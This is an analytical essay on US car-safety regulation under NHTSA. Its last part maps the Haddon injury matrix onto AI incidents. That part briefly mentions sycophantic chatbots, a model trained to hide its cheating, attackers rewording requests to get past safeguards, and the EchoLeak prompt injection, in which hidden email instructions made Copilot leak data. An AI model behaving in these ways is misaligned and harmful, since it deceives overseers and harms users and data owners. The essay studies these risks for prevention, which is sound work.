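The passive restraint requirement remained unsettled for years. When the Department of Transportation (1976) called a public hearing on it, manufacturers could still choose among three options, and the Secretary proposed to extend that choice for another year. His successor issued a new passive restraint rule in 1977. A federal appeals court upheld the rule two years later in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* and noted that, like the 1972 version, it did not require a particular device.

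Given that freedom, most manufacturers planned to comply with automatic belts that the occupant could unbuckle and leave undone. The Reagan administration argued that people who had hated the interlock would detach these belts, so the rule promised no clear gain in safety. NHTSA rescinded the rule in 1981. The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency because it had not explained why it could not require airbags, or belts that people could not easily detach.

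Before *State Farm*, the courts had asked NHTSA to justify rules it imposed; in that case, they also required it to justify removing one. An anticipatory standard may be hard to defend in court, but once it is in place, a later government needs reasons to withdraw it.

In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, then Secretary of Transportation, ordered automatic protection to be phased in unless enough states passed seat belt laws. Too few passed them in the required form. Manufacturers could still choose automatic belts, but buyers thought airbags were safer, and by the early 1990s a driver's airbag helped to sell a car. In 1991 Congress made airbags compulsory, although the original rule had let manufacturers pass a test by any means.

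### The deaths from airbags

In the early 1990s airbags began to kill people in crashes they should have survived, many at low speed. By 1 June 1998 NHTSA had counted 105 such deaths, according to Albaum. Forty of the dead were drivers, including 30 women, 12 of whom were no taller than 5 feet 2 inches. The other 65 were passengers, all but four of them infants or children. Most of the older children were apparently unrestrained, and ten of the thirteen infants were in rear-facing seats, which placed their heads close to the airbag cover. By then about 75 million vehicles had a driver's airbag, and nearly 47 million had a passenger airbag.

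NHTSA's airbag test helps to explain these deaths. The agency wanted to protect people who did not wear belts, so it required the bag to catch an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash. If the front of the car crushes by two feet and the car slows evenly, it stops in about 0.09 seconds. In that time an unbelted man travels four feet while the car travels two, so he moves two feet closer to the dashboard. The bag has to fill before he gets there and be firm enough to stop him. A small woman who sits close to the wheel, or a child thrown forward by braking, may already be touching the cover when the bag bursts out. The bag then transfers mechanical energy to her or the child, which makes it a "vehicle" of injury in Haddon's terms.

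Engineers had known about the danger for more than twenty years. In 1972 the Sixth Circuit listed harm to people sitting out of position among the problems that developers had solved or were still working on, and one supplier expected to deal soon with the case of a child standing near the dashboard. Manufacturers arguing against airbags cited the danger to unrestrained children more than once, then withdrew the objection. None of the passenger airbags later sold limited their deployment to protect a child. NHTSA's test did not include a child, so a manufacturer could pass without solving the problem.

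Airbags still saved more people than they killed. NHTSA estimated in March 1997 that they had saved 1,639 drivers and 189 passengers. But they shifted some of the risk to children. The insurers' institute found 18 percent fewer deaths than expected among front passengers in frontal crashes, but 33 percent more among children under ten. NHTSA estimated the extra risk for children under 13 at 13.5 percent.

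The corrections came in stages. In December 1991 NHTSA warned parents not to put rear-facing seats in front of a passenger airbag. The following year the manufacturers' association petitioned for a label saying that airbags could kill people close to the steering wheel. The insurers' institute opposed it, partly because sitting close to the wheel is dangerous in any crash. In 1995 NHTSA allowed cut-off switches in vehicles with no back seat or a back seat too small for an infant seat, and told parents to put all children under 12 in the back. In 1997 it relaxed the unbelted test so that manufacturers could install less forceful bags. Congress then ordered a rule to protect occupants of different sizes while minimising the risk to infants and children. In the notice implementing this, NHTSA replaced its single adult dummy with "an entire family of test dummies" and restored the barrier test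 for unbelted occupants.

This history doesn't show that NHTSA should have waited for more evidence before requiring airbags. A larger field trial might have revealed the danger to children, but tests with a child-sized dummy would have revealed it sooner, and the agency already had reason to run them.

### Recalls before anyone is hurt

The 1966 Act also let the government order recalls. According to Mashaw and Harfst, Congress added this power almost as an afterthought and expected little from it, because broken parts caused so few crashes. The 1974 law that banned the interlock also strengthened recalls by making repairs free to owners, doubling the fines, and giving NHTSA the power to demand documents and inspect factories.

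In a series of cases in the 1970s, the courts also took a generous view of what counts as a defect, accepting the *per se* theory. Under this theory, if more than a trivial number of safety-related parts have failed, the product has a defect and the manufacturer must recall it. The government need not show why the parts failed or that anyone was hurt. Failures caused by owners overloading their vehicles also count if the manufacturer could have foreseen the overloading. *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, decided in 1977, concerned the pitman arm, a steering part that tended to break during parking. The company forecast few injuries over the remaining life of the cars, and the trial judge found the forecast persuasive. The appeals court said he had applied the wrong legal standard by asking for data on past harm.

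NHTSA could order a recall even if no one had been injured, but under the antilock ruling it needed convincing data from the road before it could enforce a rule. The difference is understandable because some parts have usually broken in customers' hands before a recall, whereas NHTSA has no such failures to cite for a rule covering all new vehicles. Judges also stopped NHTSA from using recalls to avoid its difficulties with rules. In 1988 a federal appeals court refused to order a recall of General Motors cars whose rear wheels allegedly locked too early, because no part had broken and the cars skidded no more than their competitors did. NHTSA had to write a standard if the whole industry's brakes were inadequate.

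In 2016 NHTSA considered going further, in a draft bulletin on software weaknesses that could let an attacker reach a car's brakes, steering or accelerator remotely, for example through its Wi-Fi. Even if nothing had broken and no attack had happened, "NHTSA may consider such a vulnerability to be a safety related defect" and require a recall. The agency would weigh how hard an attack would be, what skill and equipment it would take, and how long the weakness had been known.

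Tesla and two carmakers' associations objected, and one association argued that a theoretical vulnerability is not an actual risk. Safety Research & Strategies' *Autonomous Vehicles* reports that NHTSA backed off in the final bulletin that September and left cybersecurity for later guidance. The firm is a persistent critic of the agency and had filed its own comments, but nothing in its account is a reason to treat the draft position as settled law.

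### Rules that follow the industry

When NHTSA returned to major rules in the 2000s, it mostly chose devices that manufacturers were already installing. The clearest case is electronic stability control, a computer system that brakes individual wheels when a driver starts to lose control. NHTSA had spent decades on airbags, but it proposed to require stability control in September 2006 and issued the final rule in April 2007. By then, 29 percent of new light vehicles had the system, and manufacturers planned to reach 71 percent by the 2011 model year. NHTSA took its definition from the Society of Automotive Engineers and based its test on systems already on sale, 98 percent of which could pass.

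Nobody had much reason to sue over the stability control rule. NHTSA estimated that having the system in every light vehicle would prevent 5,300 to 9,600 deaths a year, but it attributed only 1,547 to 2,534 of those to the rule, because manufacturers already planned to equip many vehicles without it. Mashaw and Harfst think even the lower estimate is too high, since Ford had already announced that all its vehicles would have the system and other manufacturers would probably have followed within a few years.

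They attribute the change to what they call legal culture. In their view, American judges and politicians distrust rules that restrict a whole industry in advance, but readily accept penalties and repairs after something goes wrong. All three branches of government pushed NHTSA from standards toward recalls. Courts struck down rules and upheld recalls, and Congress banned the interlock while it strengthened recalls. From the mid-1970s the White House demanded cost-benefit analysis of new standards but never of recalls. Inside the agency, lawyers and economists gained power over safety engineers, and the enthusiastic head of rulemaking ended up at a research site in rural Ohio.

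Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, disputes much of this. He told a Senate subcommittee that the timing is wrong (*Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, 2013). NHTSA lost three cases in 1972, including the one on passive restraints, yet it issued an average of 56 final rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than in the four years before 1972. Its proposals fell sharply only after Congress banned the interlock in October 1974. He also found that NHTSA had won outright in 61 percent of 23 court decisions since 1967, and that recalls started by the agency did not surge after it lost cases over rules or won cases over recalls.

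The average number of final rules fell from 49 a year in the first decade to 19 in the second. Coglianese suggests three causes other than the courts: a new agency writes many rules at first because it has a whole field to cover, public support for car safety rules had weakened, and NHTSA's budget had shrunk. In 1976 a House committee blamed the slowdown on complex issues, weak public support, industry resistance and political interference, and did not mention the courts.

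Mashaw and Harfst answer that the number of rules is a poor measure of what they require, because a minor amendment and the passive restraint standard each count as one. A good record in court also proves little if the agency has stopped issuing rules that anyone would want to challenge.

Coglianese is more convincing about the dates, and the drop in proposals after October 1974 suggests that angry drivers discouraged the agency at least as much as judges did. His figures, however, do not measure the change in what NHTSA required. The agency kept writing rules but largely stopped requiring things that manufacturers did not already make or plan to make.

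The current rule on automatic emergency braking is more ambitious. These systems detect an obstacle and brake if the driver does not. Almost all new light vehicles have one, so the device itself already has a record on the road. But the standard requires it to work at up to 90 mph and to avoid hitting cars and pedestrians in a range of tests, and present systems often cannot do this at high speed or in poor light. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of 24 November 2026, the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Despite the title, the extension is still a proposal. It would move the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and the public has 60 days to comment. NHTSA has asked for data on practicability and on cars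 that brake when nothing is in the way. This time it is asking before the rule takes effect, and some of the data can come from the millions of cars already on the road.

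## Did the car standards save lives, and whom did they leave out?

Safety equipment in cars and light trucks (pickups, vans and SUVs) saved more than 860,000 lives in the United States between 1968 and 2019, according to *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), which NHTSA published. The study attributes 552,174 of those lives, or 64 percent, to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) and the rest to equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily. NHTSA's accompanying press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credited the standards with all 860,000.

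Simons and colleagues put the total cost of car safety equipment, including the fuel needed to carry its weight, at just over $1 trillion. They value the benefits at $17.3 trillion, or $3.7 trillion counting only avoided economic losses such as medical bills and missed work. The equipment was plainly worth having, but it is much harder to say how much of the benefit would have come without a regulator.

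### How NHTSA counts a death that did not happen

Nobody can observe a life saved, so NHTSA estimates the number from the deaths that did occur. Its statisticians first estimate how well each safety device works by comparing vehicles that have it with vehicles built just before it appeared. NHTSA had completed 82 of these evaluations by January 2015, when it published an earlier estimate of lives saved. The statisticians then take each death in the national file of fatal crashes, identify the devices in the vehicle, and calculate how much higher the risk of death would have been without them.

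Suppose a device cuts the risk of dying in a crash by 20 percent, and 800 people die in one year in cars that have it. Without the device 1,000 would have died, so it saved 200. In general, if *D* people die in cars with a device that cuts the risk by a fraction *e*, the device saved *D* × *e* / (1 − *e*) lives. Deaths in cars without the device don't enter this calculation. As owners replace those cars with ones that have the device, the number of lives saved each year grows, even though the device works no better.

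The effects of several safety devices multiply. If one cuts the risk of death by 20 percent and another cuts it by 45 percent, together they leave 0.80 × 0.55, or 44 percent, of the original risk. NHTSA estimated that the average vehicle on the road in 2012 also had 44 percent of the risk it would have had with 1955 technology. That year 21,696 occupants died. With 1955 technology, the number would have been 21,696 / 0.44, or about 49,300, which implies that about 27,600 lives were saved. NHTSA calculated its own total case by case and got 27,621.

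Simons and colleagues then divide the credit between manufacturers and standards. They take the share of new vehicles that already had a device in the last model year before NHTSA proposed a rule, and assume that this share would never have changed without the rule. In their example, 30 percent of new cars meet the standard in that year, 50 percent the next year and 100 percent from then on. Manufacturers get credit for 30 percent in every later year, and the standard gets the rest, which is 20 percent in the first year and 70 percent after that. Once all the cars on the road date from the years of full compliance, a device that saves 200 lives a year would earn manufacturers credit for 60 and the standard credit for 140.

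### What would have happened anyway

The estimate of 140 lives saved a year assumes that, without a rule, manufacturers would have put the device in only 30 percent of cars. If it would have spread to 90 percent anyway, the rule saves 20 lives a year.

The assumed level of voluntary installation can matter a great deal, as it does for electronic stability control. Simons and colleagues treat voluntary installation as staying at about its 2007 level, when 20 percent of new cars and 49 percent of new light trucks had the system, even though manufacturers already planned to install it in a much larger share.

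Simons and colleagues have a reasonable defence. A proposal is a strong sign that a rule is coming, and manufacturers often start early to spread out their design costs. Some of the growth after a proposal is therefore a response to it. Some early devices may also have fallen short of the final standard, in which case the rule deserves more credit. Neither point shows what manufacturers would have done without the rule.

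Mashaw and Harfst think manufacturers would often have put safety devices in most new cars without being required to. All eighteen devices that NHTSA's 2004 study credited with saving lives in passenger cars were on sale before the agency required them. Fourteen were in at least half of new cars by the time the standard took effect. Buyers come to expect such features, and a manufacturer that leaves out something its competitors provide risks losing a lawsuit. But nine of the fourteen were covered by the agency's initial standards, which Congress had told it to base on existing ones, so it is no surprise that they were already common. Mashaw and Harfst also concede that they have no data to project what manufacturers would have done without the requirements.

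Their other objection is that nearly three quarters of the fall in the death rate did not depend on vehicle technology. According to NHTSA, deaths of car and light truck occupants fell from 4.57 per 100 million miles in 1966 to 0.82 in 2012. NHTSA estimated that without vehicle safety technology the rate would still have fallen to 1.96, because of safer roads, better trauma care, less drunk driving and a smaller share of young drivers.

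This is less damaging than it sounds, because each share depends on the order of subtraction. Between 1960 and 2012 the death rate per mile fell by 81 percent. NHTSA's 2015 analysis found that vehicle technology reduced the risk to 44 percent of its former level and everything else reduced it to 43 percent, which together leave 19 percent (0.44 × 0.43). Subtracting the effect of everything else first credits it with 57 of the 81 points, or 70 percent, while subtracting the effect of vehicle technology first credits that with 56 points, or 69 percent. Neither order is more correct, so it seems fairer to say that each cut the risk by more than half. A rate of 1.96 in 2012 instead of 0.82 would also have meant more than twice as many deaths.

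The objection about adoption is the most serious one. The devices saved a great many people, and the standards were responsible for an uncertain share of those lives, probably less than 64 percent.

### Drivers or cars?

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman accepted that the devices work in a crash but argued that people who feel better protected drive less carefully. He used data from the years before 1966 to predict how many people would have died on the roads without the new standards, and found that actual deaths were no lower. In his account, occupants had become somewhat safer while pedestrians had become less safe.

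Later researchers mostly found a much smaller effect from changes in driving, or none. Robert Crandall and John Graham concluded in 1984 that the standards had saved far more occupants than any change in driving had killed. In a 2003 study of state seat belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belt use reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered other people. They thought belts saved fewer lives than NHTSA claimed.

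NHTSA's method could not have detected Peltzman's effect. It starts from crashes that happened, so if wearing belts led people to take risks that caused extra crashes, the method would count the lives belts saved in those crashes but not the belts' role in causing them. The 2015 figures allow a rough check. From 1983 to 2012, NHTSA's index of vehicle risk fell from 87 to 44. If drivers had cancelled out the whole gain by taking more risks, the index for everything else would have had to double, from 51 to about 101, but it fell to 43. Better medicine and roads could have hidden some extra risk-taking, but hardly that much. However, the check covers only people inside vehicles, and Peltzman was also worried about the people outside.

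Leonard Evans, a physicist who spent more than thirty years at General Motors, argued in *Traffic Safety* (2004) that American policy had focused too much on vehicles, especially airbags, and too little on laws about speed, alcohol and seat belts. From 1979 to 2002, road deaths fell by 16 percent in the United States and by roughly half in Britain, Canada and Australia. Evans blamed the smaller American decline on this focus, and said other countries had pursued such laws harder.

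Evans's figures suggest that the vehicle standards were not enough. Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret, though, because traffic growth, fuel prices and the mix of urban and rural driving all affect the totals.

In the Haddon matrix, this is a dispute over whether to work on the human column or the vehicle column. People who favour the human column often cite NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey*, published in 2008. Investigators went to the scenes of 5,471 crashes and recorded a "critical reason" for each, the last failure in the chain of events. They assigned it to a driver in 5,096 crashes (93 percent), to a vehicle in 130 (2.4 percent), and to the road or weather in 135.

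NHTSA warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash, and one of its examples shows why. A young woman lost control of a pickup on a wet, curving highway, hit a concrete wall and bounced back into a minivan. Her rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left, and she had felt the back of the truck slip. The investigators recorded the tyres as an associated factor, but they gave the critical reason as driver error because she was going too fast for heavy rain. Better tyres or stability control might have prevented this crash. Haddon would have added that changing the vehicle can help even when the cause of a crash is purely human.

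The history of seat belts suggests that the two sides have less to disagree about than they think. According to NHTSA's *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019*, belt use saved 404,000 lives between 1975 and 2019, which makes it by far the most important item in the count of lives saved. Cars had had belts since the 1960s, but fewer than 15 percent of people wore them in 1983. By 2007 more than 80 percent did. NHTSA's index of vehicle risk includes the effect of belt use, and its only sudden improvement came between 1984 and 1988, when states began to pass belt laws.

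A good part of what NHTSA counts as vehicle safety is therefore a change in behaviour that the law brought about. Haddon's evidence against active measures came from attempts at persuasion, such as the television campaign that failed to get anyone to buckle up. It did not show that a law with a fine would fail too. But state belt laws would have been useless without belts in cars, which a federal standard had already required.

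### Do recalls prevent crashes?

If a vehicle fault is the critical reason in only 2.4 percent of crashes, recalls can help only to a limited extent. In 1976 NHTSA's advisory council asked whether the benefits of recalls justified their cost, and answered, "Curiously, no one knows." Forty years later, Mashaw and Harfst thought this was still true. They estimated the direct cost at about $100 a vehicle. With some 21 million vehicles recalled in an average year, that comes to $2.1 billion, and damage to manufacturers' share prices may double it. Owners never take about a quarter of recalled vehicles back for the repair.

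The main attempt to measure the benefit is *Do Vehicle Recalls Reduce the Number of Accidents?*, by the economists Benitez-Silva and Bae (2005). They combined individual drivers' accident records with recall data and estimated that a 10 percent increase in a model's recall rate reduces its accidents by around 2 percent. The 2011 journal version gave a lower estimate, between 0.78 and 1.6 percent. Recalls that NHTSA classed as hazardous had a larger effect. Models whose owners more often got the repair done had fewer accidents in the following years, as would be expected if the repairs prevented accidents.

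The estimate may still be too high. If the relationship held for larger changes, doubling a model's recall rate would prevent more than 5 percent of its accidents, at least twice the share that the 2008 survey attributed to vehicles. Either the survey missed many crashes in which a defect played some part, or the economists measured the effect of something besides repairs, such as owners driving more carefully after an alarming recall letter. Mashaw and Harfst cite a figure from the same economists of ten percent fewer accidents among affected vehicles, along with a critic's doubt that the economists had ruled out other explanations. Recalls probably do some good, but the evidence for them is much thinner than the evidence for the standards, even though courts and Congress have treated recalls far more favorably.

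### The people outside the car

Almost everything so far concerns people inside vehicles. The 81 percent fall in the death rate covers only occupants of cars and light trucks. Simons and colleagues also count pedestrians and cyclists saved by safety equipment, such as better brakes, but not the extra deaths that heavier or taller vehicles cause among people outside them.

The mass and shape of the vehicles explain these deaths. When two vehicles collide head-on and lock together, each one's speed changes in inverse proportion to its mass. If a 6,000-pound pickup and a 3,000-pound car meet at 30 miles per hour each, the pickup's speed changes by 20 miles per hour and the car's by 40. The pickup also rides higher, so its front can strike the car's passenger compartment instead of the part designed to crumple. Specialists call this mismatch crash incompatibility. Pedestrians have no such protection,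 and a tall, blunt front makes the blow worse.

*The Road to Transportation Justice* (Saylor, 2022), a history of NHTSA's work on the problem, reports that the agency's researchers had identified the danger to both groups by the mid-1970s. NHTSA tried repeatedly to write rules until the mid-1990s, but it postponed them, gave them lower priority and eventually abandoned them.

Jeffrey Runge, the head of NHTSA, and Joan Claybrook, who had run the agency in the 1970s, described two dangers at a Senate hearing in February 2003. These were rollovers and crash incompatibility, and each killed about 2,000 people a year. Runge had just told reporters that he would not let his daughter drive an SUV prone to rolling over "if it was the last one on earth". In head-on collisions between a pickup and a car, the people in the car were 6.2 times as likely to die as those in the pickup. In side impacts,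 they were 26 times as likely.

In 2005 Congress told NHTSA to write a rule on rollovers, which mostly kill people in the SUV itself, and by April 2007 NHTSA had required stability control on future models. Incompatibility between light trucks and cars mostly kills people in the cars, and NHTSA let manufacturers address it with voluntary standards, over the objections of safety groups. By 2010 the manufacturers had certified that every light truck on sale complied. An NHTSA evaluation then found 8 percent fewer deaths in the cars that light trucks hit, but 5 percent more when the truck was a pickup. As late as 2016, an SUV that collided with a car was 28 percent more likely than another car to kill someone in that car, and a pickup was 158 percent more likely.

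Saylor blames a habit of treating car safety as consumer protection. SUV buyers have good reason to want a vehicle that stays upright, but little reason to choose one that does less harm to strangers, particularly if it protects their own families less. Mashaw and Harfst's history offers another explanation. Stability control was already spreading when NHTSA required it, whereas a binding rule on compatibility could have forced manufacturers to redesign some of their best-selling vehicles. The two explanations overlap, since manufacturers had started installing stability control partly because buyers could see that it benefited them.

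Pedestrian deaths rose by more than half in a decade, to over 6,500 in 2019, while the overall traffic death rate fell. Saylor attributes this rise directly to the growth of light trucks, which made up nearly three quarters of new sales by 2020. The design of these vehicles helps explain why more of the pedestrians they hit die. It is less clear that it explains why drivers hit more pedestrians, though a high bonnet can hide a person from view. Pedestrians have no say in which vehicles other people buy, and the victims are disproportionately poor people and people of colour.

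NHTSA had about as good a record of this harm as a regulator could hope for. The mechanism was well understood, and the agency had decades of research, yearly counts of the dead and clear legal power to act. Evidence this good led to a standard a little over four years after the hearing when the victims were the industry's customers, but to a voluntary agreement when they were third parties. Recorded injuries to third parties went decades without leading to a rule, although people who want to wait for recorded injuries before regulating usually assume that a rule will follow.

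The matrix does not prevent this omission. Its "human" column can include pedestrians as well as drivers, but a planner who thinks of the driver as the only person at risk will fill it in without noticing that pedestrians are missing.

NHTSA has since taken some steps to protect pedestrians. In September 2024 it proposed a test of how badly a vehicle's bonnet would injure a pedestrian's head. Its standard on automatic emergency braking, which it now proposes to delay, covers crashes with pedestrians as well as with other cars. But automatic braking also helps the buyer avoid crashes, and manufacturers had widely adopted it before the rule.

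## What are the host, the agent and the environment in an AI incident?

The columns of a Haddon matrix for AI must be defined before anyone can fill it in. Haddon and others defined them for cars decades ago. Nobody seems to have published a Haddon matrix for frontier AI, so the mapping here is an inference from Haddon's theory.

The injury agent causes the most trouble. Mechanical energy breaks bones in every crash, but it isn't obvious that anything plays the same part in AI incidents. Three harms make good test cases because they have so little in common:

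- An AI agent breaks into a company's computer system.
- A user harms himself after long conversations with a chatbot.
- A criminal clones a woman's voice and uses it to ask her father for money.

### Haddon's test

Haddon held that an injury agent must be both necessary for a kind of damage and specific to it. He applied this test to a 1949 paper in which King blamed accidents on various "stresses". King's list included essentially all the true agents, but also ageing, disease and poor nutrition, which make a person easier to hurt but do not themselves inflict the injury. Haddon thought that without a necessary agent, a researcher is left with a "global web of causation" in which everything contributes and no point stands out as the place to intervene.

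People who fill in matrices often ignore the test. *Profile and risk factors in farmer injuries*, a review of published research, defines the agent as energy transferred to the farmer, but lists tools, farm vehicles, sprayers and animal handling in the agent column. This matters little for farm injuries, because people already know how a tractor hurts someone. With AI, the choice of agent affects which countermeasures a planner will notice.

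### Four candidates

The model itself fails the test for an agent on all three harms, because it is neither necessary for them nor specific to one. People broke into computers, harmed themselves and lied over the telephone before these models existed, and the same general-purpose model can write a poem or a piece of malicious code. A model is necessary for *AI-enabled* intrusion, but only by definition. By the same reasoning, the car would be the injury agent in a car crash, and Haddon warned against confusing the carrier with the agent in this way.

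Researchers can still study a model's effects without calling it a necessary agent. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) treat AI as an exposure, like air pollution, meaning that it only has to change the odds of an outcome. They add that AI can pass on the effect of something else, as when a higher income buys better AI tools and therefore better health information. This approach suits a study of whether chatbots make teenagers depressed, but it does not show an engineer where to put a barrier.

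Treating the model as the injury agent creates a practical problem with timing. In Haddon's scheme, the event is the moment the injury agent reaches the host, so the event would begin when someone opens the chatbot. *Technological folie à deux*, an article on chatbots and mental health, reports that 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week. An event that happens to so many people, nearly all of whom come to no harm, is useless for sorting countermeasures.

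Perhaps AI is only a new carrier for an old hazard such as poison, malicious code or fraud. This mapping is closest to Haddon's own practice. Baker and Haddon grouped most weapon injuries with falls and vehicle crashes because mechanical energy does the damage in all of them. *Death by AI*, Tuovinen's survey of fatal incidents, notes that a chatbot can cause death only indirectly, through what it suggests to the user. It also mentions criticism that Amazon's algorithm recommended products known to have been used in suicide attempts. In that case the product is plainly the hazard, and a shop can stop selling it. Treating AI as the carrier directs attention to measures that work whether or not anyone understands the model. For example, a bank can delay an unusual transfer whether a person or an AI made the phone call that prompted it.

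But it treats too much as background. Weeks of conversation in which a chatbot agreed with a user's despair would count as one more pre-event circumstance, like living alone. It also fits badly when an AI agent does the damage with access its owner gave it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. The dangerous step was the assistant's own disclosure of confidential data, which hidden instructions in an email could trigger without the user doing anything.

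Some AI harms may have no single necessary agent. Self-harm is the strongest example. *Technological folie à deux* attributes the danger to an interaction between people's biases and chatbots' tendencies, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), role-play and the imitation of human traits. Mental illness and isolation may make some users more vulnerable. None of these factors is necessary for self-harm. The same is not true of intrusion, which requires an unauthorised action, or fraud, which requires a deception.

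The injury agent is then the harmful action or output, and the model is its vehicle. In the intrusion, the injury agent is the unauthorised access, and in the fraud it is the false request in the daughter's voice. Both pass Haddon's test, but the messages that encourage a user to harm himself fail it, because people also harm themselves without such messages. In that case, "injury agent" loosely describes a contributing cause, and the planner also has to consider the hazard that exists without the messages.

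Another weakness of the mapping is that the same output can be harmful or harmless. For example, a request for payment is routine when it comes from a colleague but criminal when it comes from an impostor. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, points out that a safeguard against phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, will probably block some honest emails too. Energy can also be harmful or harmless, though, as in Haddon's example of the astronaut.

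Despite these faults, the injury agent from here on is the harmful action or output, and the vehicle is the AI system that produces it. This mapping best separates the countermeasures that apply before, during and after the event. In the voice fraud, the event begins when the father hears the false request. Before that, the company that sells the voice model can check that the speaker agreed to the copying. During the call, the father can hang up and ring his daughter. Afterwards, the bank can try to recover the money. If the model were the injury agent, the event would begin when the criminal started using it, well before the father was in any danger. If fraud in general were the injury agent, a planner could easily forget the check on the speaker's consent, because ordinary telephone fraud has no such step.

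### Who and what goes in each column

The vehicle includes both the model and its "scaffolding", which Ezell and colleagues describe as the code that passes instructions to a model, handles its outputs and connects it to tools. Scaffolding is included because a fault in it can cause an incident even if the model is sound.

A malicious user fits Haddon's term "vector", which means a living carrier. He listed assassins, along with wild animals and spears, among the vectors and vehicles of injury. Later work has applied the matrix to deliberate attacks; *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies*, for example, covers terrorist bombings on underground trains. An AI agent may act with little supervision, but it is not alive, so it remains a vehicle.

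Many AI incidents have no vector. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, found some malicious intent in only 8 of the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports. In Hoffmann's (2025) random sample of 200 incidents from the same database, at least 48 involved misuse or a tool built to do harm. The two counts used different rules, so they don't show a trend, but a matrix with no place for malicious users would leave out many incidents.

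The host can be a user, a third party or an organisation. Third parties are easy to forget, as pedestrians were with cars. Parikh and colleagues distinguish personal exposure, in which someone chooses to use an AI tool, from ambient exposure, in which other people's use of AI affects them. For example, an insurer may use AI to decide a customer's claim, or a hospital may use it to decide how long a patient waits. In an American survey they cite, 73 percent of adults without a high school diploma said they rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree. People who never use AI can still be hurt by it, and they have little say in its design.

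*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) treats AI agents more like patients. It proposes following groups of them, as medical researchers do with people, to learn which habits go with a higher or lower risk of bad outcomes. One of its case studies asks whether agents that check their work produce more accurate analyses. This is a promising way to study the vehicle, but the AI agent is not the one harmed. Even when an attacker hijacks an agent, the loss falls on someone else. A hijacked agent is like a mosquito that has picked up the malaria parasite, which is still the vector even though it had to be infected first.

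The technical environment consists of the networks, tools and permissions around the AI system. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent with more access than its task needs, which an attacker can exploit. The social environment consists of laws, norms, commercial pressures and the people who supervise the system. Haddon put better supervision of a factory worker in the environment column, and the employee who approves an AI system's decisions belongs there for the same reason.

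The table applies these definitions to the three harms. Its entries are inferences, not findings from incident reports.

| Element | Intrusion by an AI agent | Self-harm after chatbot conversations | Fraud with a cloned voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The organisation and the people whose data it holds | The user | The father, and the daughter whose voice the criminal copied |
| Injury agent | Unauthorised access or commands | Messages that encourage self-harm (a contributing cause) | A false request in a familiar voice |
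| Vehicle | The AI agent | The chatbot | The voice-cloning system |
| Vector | Whoever directed the attack, if anyone did | Usually none | The criminal |
| Technical environment | Networks, passwords, permissions | Age checks, links to a crisis line | Telephone and payment systems |
| Social environment | Supervision, security rules, pressure to deploy quickly | Family, access to care, the company's interest in longer use | Banking rules, criminal law |

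Some factors could go in more than one column. A filter that blocks dangerous commands is part of the vehicle if the developer builds it into the AI agent, and part of the technical environment if the customer installs it on the network. Ezell and colleagues have the same problem with their own scheme and advise putting a factor wherever it best helps people find a remedy. That seems right here too, as long as the planner does not count the filter twice.

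### Where the analogy strains

Unlike the mechanical energy in a car crash, which stays the same when an engineer pads the dashboard, a model may change its behaviour in response to a safety measure. Ezell and colleagues report that developers who penalise a model for reasoning about how to cheat can end up teaching it to hide the undesirable behaviour. People adapt as well. Hoffmann describes hackers trying dozens of wordings of a request to get past a model's safeguards, and notes that a defence against one attack often does not stop similar ones. Bacteria similarly evolve resistance to antibiotics, so the older comparison with infection fits better here than the comparison with crashes.

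Copying is a harder problem, because many instances of one model run at the same time. Parikh and colleagues observe that a single update can change the exposure of millions of people wherever they live. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have caused the problem together. A contaminated waterworks is a closer parallel than a pathogen that spreads from person to person, because that kind of spread often gives officials some time to notice an outbreak. Centralisation also makes repair easier. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace every copy there, whereas a car recall depends on the owners. The company cannot replace copies that other people have downloaded.

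Haddon's 48-hour limit would exclude a lot of AI harm. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of 35 studies, describes effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot as "gradual" or "progressive". Many infections also develop slowly, and Haddon did not treat the limit as important. The matrix can therefore include a harm that takes months, if it has an identifiable host.

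Hoffmann's examples include diffuse harms, such as the effects of AI's energy use and of students' overreliance on AI. These rarely appear as separate incidents, and they have no particular moment to divide into before, during and after. *Risk of What*, a paper on the scope of AI safety, argues that safety should cover non-physical harms but that trying to cover systemic harms as such would overextend it. The matrix needs a similar limit. It can include a person's financial loss or psychological injury, but a gradual decline in what a generation of students learns requires a different kind of analysis.

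Even when there is one identifiable victim, the event may have no clear beginning. For example, a user tells a chatbot about a fear, the chatbot agrees, and the user returns more convinced. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes such a loop, in which constant agreement may weaken people's ability to correct themselves and also keep them talking. The harm may not come from any single message, whereas an infection begins on a particular day even if doctors cannot tell which.

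The planner has to choose when the event starts and keep to that choice, as with the dropped cigarette in a house fire. If the event starts with the model's first message that encourages self-harm, a reminder to take a break after an hour's use is usually a pre-event measure, and a link to a crisis line that appears in response to the message is an event measure. If the event is the act of self-harm, both are pre-event measures. The earlier starting point is more useful for AI developers because it helps them see that they can still act after the model has begun to go wrong.

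### What other tools add

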